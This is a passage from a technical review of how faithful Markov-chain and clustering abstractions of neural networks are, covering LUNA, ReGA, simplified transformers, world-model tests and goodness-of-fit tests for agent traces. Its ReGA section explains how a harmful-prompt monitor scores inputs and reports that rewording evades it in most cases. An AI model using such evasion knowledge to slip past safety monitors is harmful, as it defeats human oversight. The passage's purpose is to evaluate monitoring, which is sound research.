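| Semantics entropy | −0.59 | 0.97 |
| Surprise level | −0.23 | 0.88 |
| Instant value trend | −0.57 | −0.03 |
| n-gram value trend | −0.75 | 0.60 |
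| n-gram derivative trend | −0.65 | 0.48 |

Only preciseness and the instant value trend correlate with usefulness in the same direction on all ten tasks, and the correlation for the instant value trend is often weak. Perplexity correlates positively on nine tasks. Coverage is a poor guide, since its correlation is negative on six tasks and positive on four.

The definition of coverage may explain part of this. The best settings for detecting adversarial texts in Alpaca used grids of at least ten billion cells, but the dataset contains only 11,484 texts. Even at 100 tokens per text, fewer than one cell in 8,000 could contain any data. Most steps of a new text probably land in an empty cell, but a step counts as unseen only if it falls outside the grid's outer limits.

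As with the fine grids in *DeepStellar*, the chain is mostly a record of the training traces. It can still help with detection, because only transitions that occurred in training get a positive probability. Song and colleagues remark that the transition probability indicates to some extent whether a sequence was in the training data. In a separate experiment with five principal components, AUC rose as they refined the grid, then fell quickly to 0.5, presumably because hardly any new transition still matched one from training.

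The correlations also pool Markov chains with hidden Markov models. The five best settings on every task were Markov chains, although three quarters of all settings were hidden Markov models. A metric that tended to be higher for Markov chains would therefore correlate with AUC even if it were useless for choosing among them. Separate correlations for each kind of model would show whether this is happening, but Song and colleagues do not report them.

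### Preciseness and the labels it shares with AUC

The high correlation for preciseness is a weaker result than it sounds because preciseness and AUC evaluate almost the same thing. On TruthfulQA, for example, the abstraction estimates whether an answer is true. Preciseness compares these estimates with the true labels, and AUC measures how well they rank true answers above untrue ones. Both metrics require labelled test data, so an analyst who can calculate preciseness can also calculate AUC directly.

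On two tasks the agreement is nearly perfect. Song and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of settings:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Tau between preciseness and AUC is 1.00 for Llama2 on TruthfulQA and for CodeLlama on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If tau covers all 180 settings and there are no ties, rounding allows the two measures to rank at most about 40 of the 16,110 pairs of settings in opposite order. Two independent measures of quality would be unlikely to agree so closely. The result shows that the numbers attached to states are useful for detection when they are accurate, which is true almost by definition.

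Song and colleagues suggest that practitioners pick metrics that correlate well with AUC, then choose the setting that ranks best on those metrics. For hallucination, they use preciseness, semantics entropy, succinctness and perplexity. The method found the best setting on all four code tasks, but the correlations came from those same tasks, and one of the metrics is nearly a copy of the result. A fairer test would choose the metrics on some tasks and apply them to others.

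Even in this favourable test, the method did not always choose one of the best settings. For Llama2 on TruthfulQA, it chose a setting with an AUC of 0.65, while the five best settings scored from 0.68 to 0.69. For Alpaca on adversarial texts, it chose one with an AUC of 0.75, while the best scored 0.83.

Some of the published figures also contain errors. Tau for surprise level on Alpaca's adversarial task is printed as −1.23, but tau cannot be lower than −1. The AUC of the best setting for Llama2 on adversarial texts is 0.80 in two tables and 0.85 in a third. Alpaca's style and adversarial tasks use different data but have almost identical Pearson correlations for all six metrics of the abstraction, including 0.46 for perplexity in both, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. None of this changes the broad pattern, but small differences between correlations deserve little weight.

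### Perplexity as fit and as separation

Song and colleagues interpret the correlation between perplexity and AUC as evidence that abstractions that mimic the language model well also detect abnormal outputs well. This would be the most interesting finding in *LUNA* because it would connect fidelity with usefulness, but their interpretation depends on what the perplexity figure measures.

The *framework design* page on the project's website describes perplexity only as fit to the training distribution, but the appendix to *LUNA* defines the value as a difference between normal and abnormal data, which measures separation. These two definitions can rank chains in opposite orders. Suppose one chain has a perplexity of 5 on both normal and abnormal traces, and another has 50 on normal traces and 90 on abnormal ones. The first predicts normal traces much better, but only the second separates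 the two groups.

If the appendix is right, a high value on this metric means that the chain treats normal and abnormal data differently, so we would expect it to tell them apart well. The metric and the detector overlap even more on the style and adversarial tasks, where the detector's score for a trace is the arithmetic mean of the transition probabilities and perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. The correlations of 0.90 for Llama2 on these two tasks are therefore little evidence of whether the chain fits the model.

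On the TruthfulQA and code tasks, the detector uses correctness labels instead of transition probabilities, so the comparison is more informative. The correlations are −0.08 for Alpaca, 0.63 for Llama2 and between 0.37 and 0.61 for CodeLlama. Groupings of hidden states that separate correct from incorrect outputs by their labels apparently often separate them by their transitions too. This finding is still about separation. To test the link with fidelity, one would correlate AUC with perplexity on normal held-out traces alone, measured for each chain against the control that ignores the current state.

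### Settings left out of the averages

Song and colleagues summarize AUC only for those of the 180 settings in which a Mann–Whitney test found a significant difference between the transition probabilities of normal and abnormal data. Depending on the task, between 20% and 64% of settings passed this test.

This selection probably makes the averages look better. The Mann–Whitney statistic $U$ counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. For groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, $U/(n_1n_2)$ is the AUC of those values. The filter therefore removes settings whose transition probabilities have an AUC that the test can't distinguish from 0.5. The detector uses these same probabilities on the style and adversarial tasks.

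For Alpaca, 51% of settings passed on the style task, and their mean AUC was 0.55. If the rest were at chance level, the mean over all settings would be about 0.53. On the adversarial task, 51% also passed, and the mean would fall from 0.59 to about 0.55. The effect of including the failed settings is harder to estimate on the TruthfulQA and code tasks, because a setting can fail a test of its transitions and still have informative states. Only 20% of Alpaca's settings passed on TruthfulQA, but their mean AUC was 0.67, higher than on either of its other tasks.

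Passing the test does not mean much by itself, either. The test treats every transition as an independent observation, although the steps of one output are related, so its p-values are too small. For one randomly chosen TruthfulQA setting, the p-value was about $10^{-206}$. With one observation per question, the usual large-sample version of the test could not have given a p-value below about $10^{-134}$, even if the groups did not overlap at all. On some tasks, the lowest AUC among the settings that passed was 0.50, so a statistically significant difference can be useless in practice.

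### ReGA, a chain that fits only safe inputs

None of LUNA's twelve metrics compares the abstraction's predictions with what the language model does next. A later paper, *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026), reports much better detection than LUNA, but its scores also omit this comparison. *ReGA* uses Markov chains to recognise harmful requests and conversations. It keeps only a few directions of the hidden state, chosen using examples of safe and harmful text, and groups the reduced states into 32 clusters with K-means.

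Each abstract state in *ReGA* has a safety score, which is the share of safe inputs among the training inputs that end there. The transition probabilities come from safe inputs only. The score of a new input is the sum of the safety scores of its last few states and the probabilities of the transitions between them. One harmful prompt in the paper is a request for a script to exploit weaknesses in software. Its last five states have safety scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the four transitions have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The total is about 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so the system classifies the prompt as unsafe.

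Wei and colleagues tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral, Koala and Baichuan. The average AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. Three models with 13 or 14 billion parameters scored at least 0.980. The paper also reports accuracy at the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the training data, and at one low enough to let every safe training input through. These scores measure how well the system separates safe from harmful text, and none is a fidelity score.

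Low fidelity on harmful inputs is part of the design. The chain gave probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00 to transitions the model made on the harmful prompt. If Wei and colleagues had also counted transitions from harmful text, the chain would have predicted such transitions better and been more faithful to the model overall. But harmful prompts would then have received higher transition scores, making them harder to detect.

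Adding transition scores to state scores seems to help. On prompts, the average AUC was 0.920 for state scores, 0.865 for transition scores and 0.975 for the two together. However, some of the improvement may come from using more measurements, because the separate figures appear to be averages over individual states and transitions, while the combined score adds up several of each.

An abstraction can detect these harmful prompts almost perfectly while discarding nearly everything else the model represents about the text. With 32 clusters and only two directions of the hidden state, the AUC for Vicuna on prompts was 0.999, compared with 0.992 for eight directions.

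Wei and colleagues also built a more general chain in the style of *LUNA*, using ordinary text and a broader set of features. At the threshold that gave the highest training accuracy, it recognised 21% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 81% for *ReGA*. It also classified fewer ordinary chat messages correctly, 87% against 97%. They did not measure how faithful either chain was, so it is unclear whether the more useful chain was also less faithful.

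Usefulness scores also depend on the test data. The AUC figures come from new examples in the two datasets used for training, one of safe text and one of harmful text. Average accuracy fell to 35% on harmful requests that attackers had reworded to avoid detection.

### Checking states against the model's output

A fidelity test for such abstractions would need to involve the language model's own predictions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* takes a step in this direction for agents by requiring evidence that a chain fits before anyone uses it. For internal states, X's experiments on small transformers include two checks that *LUNA* and *ReGA* lack.

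One is a likelihood test of the transitions on held-out traces. X compared the chain with the control that ignores the current state. In the easy setting, where the visible symbols strongly indicated the state, the chain reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 1.371 to 1.266. The reduction was 0.032 in the intermediate setting and almost zero in the hard one. Using the previous two states instead of one helped only slightly more, so a first-order chain captured most of what the recent states could predict.

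X's other check tests whether hidden states in the same abstract state have similar effects. He replaced the transformer's internal vector at one position with a vector from a different sequence, let the transformer continue, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. In the easy setting, the divergence was 0.009 when both vectors belonged to the same abstract state and 0.236 when they belonged to different ones. In the hard setting, the figures were 0.001 and 0.003, so whether the vectors shared an abstract state made very little difference to the output.

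X also replaced internal vectors with cluster centres and compared the output with the correct distribution for the corresponding state. In the easy setting, the right centre reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard setting, the right and wrong centres gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

The cluster-centre test requires a known process with known states, which natural language does not provide. The likelihood test and the exchange of vectors need only the model, its traces and the groups, so researchers could apply both to abstractions like those in *LUNA*. This would measure fidelity without using the labels for normal and abnormal outputs, and researchers could then check whether the results predict AUC.

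## Fidelity of simplified models on inputs unlike the test set

X tested his chains on new sequences from the same random process that generated the data for his clusters. Most fidelity scores come from similar tests, where the held-out inputs resemble those used to build the abstraction. But analysts often want to know what a network will do in an unfamiliar situation, where the abstraction may stop matching the network without any visible sign.

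### Simplified transformers on new brackets and new programming languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how closely simplified models match the original model on inputs unlike the test set. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of properly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict the type of a closing bracket, a transformer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The transformers predicted the type perfectly on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfectly on new patterns, and with about 75% accuracy on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

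The second layer finds the open bracket by attention. It computes a query vector for the current position and compares it with a key vector for each earlier position. The positions whose keys best match the query influence the prediction most. Friedman and colleagues simplified only this step of the transformer. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries of 1,000 training strings varied most. In another, they grouped the keys and queries by K-means and replaced each new vector with the nearest cluster centre. A third version used no data and gave all the influence to the best match.

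They then counted how often the simplified and original transformers predicted the same bracket, and compared their attention patterns by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. With only four directions, the simplified transformer's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it differed considerably from the original, which was still almost always right. The clustered version had a similar gap, so an analyst who relied on either would have underestimated the original. The single-match version was faithful on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, where it would have led an analyst to overestimate the original.

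The simplified vectors still encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer differences between depths, so the simplified transformers tended to miss the correct bracket by an even number of positions. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers trained on about 200,000 Java functions. Each layer of these transformers has four attention heads, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the original on the characters it predicted correctly consistently less often for functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than for new Java functions. The gap was largest where the transformer had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement on these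 characters to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

Unfamiliar inputs did not always reduce fidelity. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap in fidelity, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Fidelity also differed little between languages for spaces and keywords, which depend more on the nearby text.

These simplified transformers keep most of the original network and have no transition table, so they are not Markov chains. Only the finding about clusters carries over to Markov abstractions, which also group vectors from familiar inputs and treat all vectors in a group alike. K-means and principal component analysis preserve the largest differences in the data, so they can discard small differences that matter only on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the clusters to more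 varied data would help in some cases, but not if the network represents the relevant feature too weakly.

Many researchers now simplify language models with transcoders, small networks that imitate one layer using a limited number of readable features. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one such simplified model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases, in a test with 50 prompts for each stage of the task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that some simplified models match the original exactly on a given prompt because they add back whatever the transcoders miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, and so may fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's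 output and how that output changes with the input.

### Why the nearest cluster gives no warning

K-means assigns a hidden state $h$ to the cluster whose centre $\mu_k$ is closest:

$$c(h)=\arg\min_k\|h-\mu_k\|.$$

K-means assigns every vector to the cluster with the closest centre, however far away that centre is. Suppose an abstraction has two clusters, with centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and all the training vectors lie within a distance of 1 from a centre. A new input then produces the hidden state (3, 40). This point is 40.01 from the second centre and 40.11 from the first, so K-means puts it in the second cluster. The chain makes the same prediction as it would for a hidden state at the centre of that cluster.

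Even a fidelity score computed on the new input may not reveal the problem. If the network stays in this distant region for 50 steps, the trace shows 50 steps in the second cluster. If the chain also predicts staying in that cluster, next-state agreement is perfect.

The bracket experiment contains a realistic case, in which K-means with 16 clusters sorted the keys and queries roughly by depth. The training strings were at most ten levels deep, so a bracket at depth 15 has to go into a cluster formed from shallower ones.

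A maximum distance for each cluster, as in *DeepCover*, would catch the vector in the two-cluster example. It may still miss others, because analysts usually reduce hidden states to a few principal components before measuring distances. If a new hidden state differs from the training data only in the directions they dropped, its remaining coordinates look normal. A grid has the same problem. Analysts can also measure how much of the vector the reduction discards and compare that with the usual amount.

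Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a similar check for language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector $x$ as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary, most of which are inactive at any one time. If $D$ is the dictionary and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, their score is

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{s}\|x-Dz\|^2+\sum_i z_i\log\Big(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\Big).$$

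In the training data, $p_i$ is the share of examples in which feature $i$ was active, and $s$ is the median squared error. The score is high if the features describe the vector badly or if the description needs features that are rarely active.

To test the idea, they trained a small language model on children's stories with no spelling mistakes. When they put one typo in every word of new stories, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. An analyst could build a similar score for a Markov chain from the distance to the nearest centre and how improbable each transition is. The score would show that an input is unfamiliar, but not whether the chain's predictions for it are wrong.

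### Searching for disagreements

An analyst can search for inputs on which the network and the abstraction disagree. The query method of Weiss and colleagues does this by comparing each proposed automaton with a coarse clustering of the network's hidden states. Suppose two strings $u$ and $v$ lead to the same cluster but to different states of the automaton. The automaton has no redundant states, so it labels $us$ and $vs$ differently for some continuation $s$. The clustering gives $us$ and $vs$ the same label, so running the network on both will show an error in the automaton, the clustering or both.

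The search can expose errors in the network as well as in the automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it labelled all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. These were three of the seven disagreements it found, and on the other four strings the network was right and the proposed automaton was wrong. Random sampling found no disagreements in 400 seconds.

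If the 2,000 test strings are independent draws from one source, a perfect score on them means, with 95% confidence, that the network's error rate on that source is below about 0.15%, since $0.9985^{2000}$ is about 0.05. This limit does not apply to strings from other sources. The invalid strings in the test set were altered versions of valid addresses, so very short strings without an @ sign may have been rare among them.

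Finding these errors did not produce a faithful automaton. The last automaton the method proposed had 134 states and close to chance accuracy on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. K-means extraction with up to 100 clusters gave an automaton that rejected every string.

They also compared the search with random sampling on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Each method had 400 seconds to improve an automaton by finding disagreements with the network:

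| Network | Agreement on training strings, search | Agreement on training strings, random sampling | Nesting depth learned, search | Nesting depth learned, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random sampling did badly because random strings are rarely deeply nested. With an alphabet of 26 letters and two parentheses, only one of the $28^6$ (about 480 million) strings of six symbols is balanced with a depth of three. The sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length.

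This comparison favours the search somewhat, because the sampler chose its symbols uniformly. The sampler's automaton for the GRU misclassified about one in eight training strings, so testing it on a few dozen of them would almost certainly have exposed a disagreement. Search is more valuable for finding errors that no available dataset would reveal. It also found one of these in this experiment, an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted despite having labelled all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

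A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the method stops when the automaton and the clustering agree, and both can be wrong in the same way. In one of 54 experiments on small random languages, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes a software testing method that does give a guarantee. This method, the W-method, generates a finite set of tests from an automaton. Any system that passes all the tests and has no more states than the automaton must give the same outputs on every input. The condition on the number of states is the difficulty for neural networks, because a network with more than ten states could match a ten-state automaton on all strings of up to 1,000 symbols and differ on longer ones.

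### Two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem

The search of Weiss and colleagues uses a continuation $s$ because of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about finite automata. In an automaton without redundant states, two histories lead to different states exactly when some continuation is valid after one history and invalid after the other.

That continuation may be long. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its score for the next move is nearly perfect, although it has learned nothing about the state of the game.

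Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are valid from state $q$ of the true automaton, and $L_m(h)$ the set that the network accepts after history $h$. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold (1% in the main tests). The boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but become invalid from $q_2$ only at their last token.

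One test, distinction, takes histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Its recall is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap(L_m(h_1)\setminus L_m(h_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}.$$

Its precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is correct. The other test, compression, takes two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so any difference in the continuations the network accepts after each history is an error. A pair scores 1 if the test finds no difference and 0 otherwise.

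### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". They used three kinds of training data: shortest routes, shortest routes on a map with altered distances, and random walks. The trained transformers produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination. The main scores were:

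| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The transformers have almost identical next-turn scores but differ clearly on the other tests. The one trained on random walks distinguishes nearly all pairs of different states, but half the time it also treats two histories that lead to the same state as different.

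Vafa and colleagues then forced the taxis to make detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
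| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 31% of the routes failed. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so roughly 32% of them would include at least one detour at that rate. If the test routes were of similar length, a single detour was usually enough to make this transformer fail. The transformer trained on random walks had seen far more ways to reach each intersection and was much more robust. Its success rate at 75% detours fell from 0.74 to 0.51 when Vafa and colleagues replaced random detours with the legal turn that the transformer considered least likely.

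They found a similar gap between accuracy and coherence in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56.

All these tests compare a network with a known automaton, such as the street map, so they do not measure the fidelity of an automaton extracted from a network. An analyst could adapt the compression test without knowing the true automaton by choosing two histories that the abstraction puts in the same state, then checking whether the network gives similar probabilities to the same continuations after each. A large difference would mean that the abstract state combines histories for which the network predicts different continuations.

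This adapted test would be useful because networks tend to form similar representations of states that have the same legal next moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sequence models on small datasets in which the correct output depended only on the true state. In the board game Othello, for example, the models' outputs depended more on which moves were legal than on the full position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found the same tendency inside the taxi transformer trained on random walks. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the internal vector was closer in direction to its own group's average than to any other group's.

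If an analyst used K-means to sort this transformer's hidden states into about 100 clusters, the clusters might therefore correspond to groups of intersections with the same exits. An automaton built on these clusters could predict which turns are legal almost perfectly without tracking the taxi's location.

### A correct map that the network sometimes misreads

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues dispute this for the transformer trained on random walks. They computed its average internal vector for each intersection, and on ordinary routes the average nearest to the current vector identified the taxi's intersection at 99.7% of steps. When they edited the vector to represent a different intersection, the next move usually changed to suit the new position, so the transformer was using the position information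 in the vector.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar situations in which the transformer's internal signal for the current position becomes weak. Because thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal space, a wrong intersection can then become the most active one and lead to an illegal move. This happens mostly when a taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such steps (at least 60 moves made, at least 20 to go) make up only 0.1% of steps on ordinary routes, but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes in that test without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

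Their results also show that a low compression score can reflect difficulty with the continuation rather than a failure to represent two histories as leading to the same place. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the transformer represented the correct intersection after both histories. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the transformer still represented the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases.

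An abstraction with one state for each intersection could have the correct map and still fail to predict these errors. The nearest-centre rule would give no sign that it had chosen the wrong intersection. The transitions might, however, because a chain built from ordinary routes would assign zero probability to a jump in the reported position between two intersections with no street between them.

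### Sampling new inputs compared with searching

Testing a simplified model on a random sample from a new source gives an estimate of its failure rate on that source, with a margin of error. Searching for inputs where it disagrees with the original model can prove that a failure exists. The search's success rate doesn't estimate how often failures would occur in normal use, because it also depends on the search method.

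Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used both approaches on transformers trained to play chess. The ones trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. In the search, an opponent considers each of its own legal moves $a$ after the game so far, $s$, and chooses the one that makes an illegal reply $b$ most probable:

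$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal}}M(b\mid s,a),$$

where $M$ is the transformer's probability. Against a transformer trained on ten million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. Choosing the legal moves that the transformer considered least likely, as in the harder taxi detours, achieved only 52%. Unusual inputs were therefore less effective than inputs chosen to cause an error. When the opponent simply played the transformer's own preferred legal moves, illegal replies occurred in 17% of games.

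A transformer trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable at first. Balogh and Jelasity then started the games from random openings instead of openings in its training data. The share of games with an illegal move rose for both kinds of opponent:

| Opening | Random opponent | Searching opponent |
|---|---|---|
| From training games | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
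| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Changing the openings and searching for errors each revealed failures that the other missed, and doing both revealed the most. The failure rate against a random opponent was low mostly because the games started from familiar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple classifier to read the position of the pieces from each transformer's internal vectors. They played the transformer trained on ten million random games against an opponent that tried to confuse this classifier. Only 14% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked would have been legal in the position the classifier reported. In the other cases, the reported position was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the transformer made it anyway. Unlike the taxi transformer, the chess transformers seem to make little use of the positions that researchers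 can read from them, so an abstraction built on those positions would describe the game more accurately than it would describe the transformer.

An analyst could run the same kind of search on an abstraction, choosing each input to maximise the difference between the abstraction's predictions and the network's. For a Markov chain, a useful target would be any input that causes a transition to which the chain assigns zero probability.

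## Goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains fitted to agent traces

An analyst who builds a chain from a log of an agent's actions usually has no access to the language model's internal vectors or probabilities, so most of the comparisons described so far are unavailable. The analyst can still use a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the traces look like the output of a Markov chain. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, accepts a chain only if it passes two such tests.

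### The two tests in TraceToChain

TraceToChain clusters the steps of each run by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. It then estimates the probabilities of moving between these working states and from each of them to success or failure. Let $Q$ be the table of probabilities between working states, $r$ the column of probabilities of moving directly to success, and $e$ a row vector that selects the starting state. The probability of success within $d$ steps is

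$$R(d)=e\,(I+Q+\dots+Q^{d-1})\,r=e\,(I-Q^d)(I-Q)^{-1}r.$$

The term $eQ^t r$ is the probability that the agent works for $t$ steps and then succeeds. As $d$ grows, $R(d)$ rises towards $R_\infty$, the probability that the agent ever succeeds.

The first test checks whether the next state depends only on the current one. It compares the chain with a two-step model, in which the next state also depends on the previous state. The two-step model always fits the data used to build it at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for its extra probabilities. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) provides one:

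$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ell,\qquad \Delta=\text{AIC}_2-\text{AIC}_1=2(k_2-k_1)-2(\ell_2-\ell_1),$$

where $k$ is the number of free probabilities, $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, and the subscripts give the number of steps remembered. TraceToChain keeps the one-step chain if $\Delta>0$.

The penalty grows quickly with the number of states. With five working states, each row has seven possible destinations and therefore six free probabilities. The one-step chain has five rows, or 30 free probabilities, and the two-step model has 25 rows, or 150. The two-step model therefore scores better only if its log-likelihood is more than 120 higher. For the 12 notes of the musical scale, *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) counts 1,452 extra probabilities in the two-step model.

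The second test is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. Among runs that succeed, the chain predicts that a share $F(d)=R(d)/R_\infty$ will do so within $d$ steps. If $\hat F(d)$ is the observed share, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D=\max_d|\hat F(d)-F(d)|.$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of times came from the same distribution. TraceToChain requires a p-value above 0.05. If either test fails, the analyst should split the traces into more uniform groups, choose different features or use a richer model.

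### Results on generated traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* first applied the tests to traces from known processes:

| Source of the traces | Corpora | Rejected by KS test | Rejected by AIC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step chain | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Two-step process | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| Chains based on MAST | 7 | 0% | 0% |

MAST is a public collection of failures in multi-agent systems. The traces in the last row came from the fitted chains, so they show only that the procedure is consistent.

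The KS test missed the two-step memory in all 15 corpora. Memory can change the order in which an agent visits its states without much effect on how long it takes to succeed. The AIC test detected the memory easily, with $\Delta$ between −1,540 and −1,310. The memory in these traces was strong, so the result does not show how well the AIC test would detect weaker dependence.

The main study generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, added noise to the features and cut about 5% of the runs short. TraceToChain built each chain from half of a framework's runs, compared it with the other half, and accepted all seven chains. The largest error in the success-by-step curve $R(d)$ was 0.053 for the worst framework, with a median of 0.048 across frameworks. With 200 test runs, the observed curve could differ from the true one by up to about 0.096 at the 95% level, so we would expect errors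 around 0.05 even from a perfect chain.

These traces came from Markov chains with noise added to the features. The study therefore shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, but not that agents behave like Markov chains. The public MAST data lack the step-by-step features the method needs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw trajectories from the benchmarks SWE-bench (software engineering) and τ-bench (conversations with tool use) for future work.

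### What the time-to-success test leaves out

The KS test uses only successful runs, so it checks neither the paths that lead to failure nor the success rate. Suppose an agent has one working state, from which it succeeds with probability 0.19 and fails with probability 0.01 at each step. It eventually succeeds in 95% of runs, but if we swap the two probabilities, it succeeds in 5%. In both cases, the share of successful runs that finish within $d$ steps is $1-0.8^d$, so the KS test cannot distinguish the two agents. The curve $R(d)$ would differ between them, but the rule for accepting a chain does not use it.

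The held-out study may have contained few failures. Its largest KS distance was 0.047, with a p-value of 0.776. The standard formula gives this p-value if about 190 to 200 of the 200 held-out runs counted as successes, and the figures for three other frameworks imply much the same. If so, the study provides little evidence about the estimated failure probabilities.

The test also has little power when successes are few. With 20 successful runs, the gap must exceed about 0.3 before the test rejects the chain at the 5% level, so a chain that predicts 40% of successes occur within five steps would often pass when the true share is 60%. With 100 successful runs, the gap must still exceed about 0.14.

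Rare slow runs are even harder to detect. If 2% of successful runs take hundreds of steps and the chain predicts that they finish quickly, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.02. The test would need roughly 4,600 successful runs to detect a gap that small.

The test appears to be even more lenient than its 5% threshold implies. All seven published held-out p-values are at least 0.776. If the test were exact and the chain correct, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and seven values this high would occur about three times in 100,000. A likely reason is that the test assumes continuous times, but agents finish after a whole number of steps, so many runs tie.

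### Memory that the Akaike test can miss

The AIC test compares total log-likelihoods, so a dependence that matters in only a few runs can pass. Suppose an agent with five working states leaves one of them 200 times. On ten of these occasions it arrived from a particular other state, and it then always fails. On the other 190 it never fails. The one-step chain gives every departure a 5% chance of failure. Knowing the previous state raises the log-likelihood by

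$$10\ln\frac{1}{0.05}+190\ln\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 39.7.$$

Random variation alone typically adds about half a point to the two-step model's advantage for each of its 120 extra probabilities, or 60 points in total. This brings the advantage to about 100, still short of the required 120. The one-step chain would probably pass, even though the previous state perfectly predicts every failure from that state.

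The AIC test between one-step and two-step models can miss longer memory completely. Suppose an agent has two working states, uses them equally often, and at each step repeats its state from three steps earlier with probability 0.9. The last two states then don't help predict the next one, so the two-step model fits no better than the one-step chain and the test keeps the chain. A three-step model would predict the next state correctly 90% of the time.

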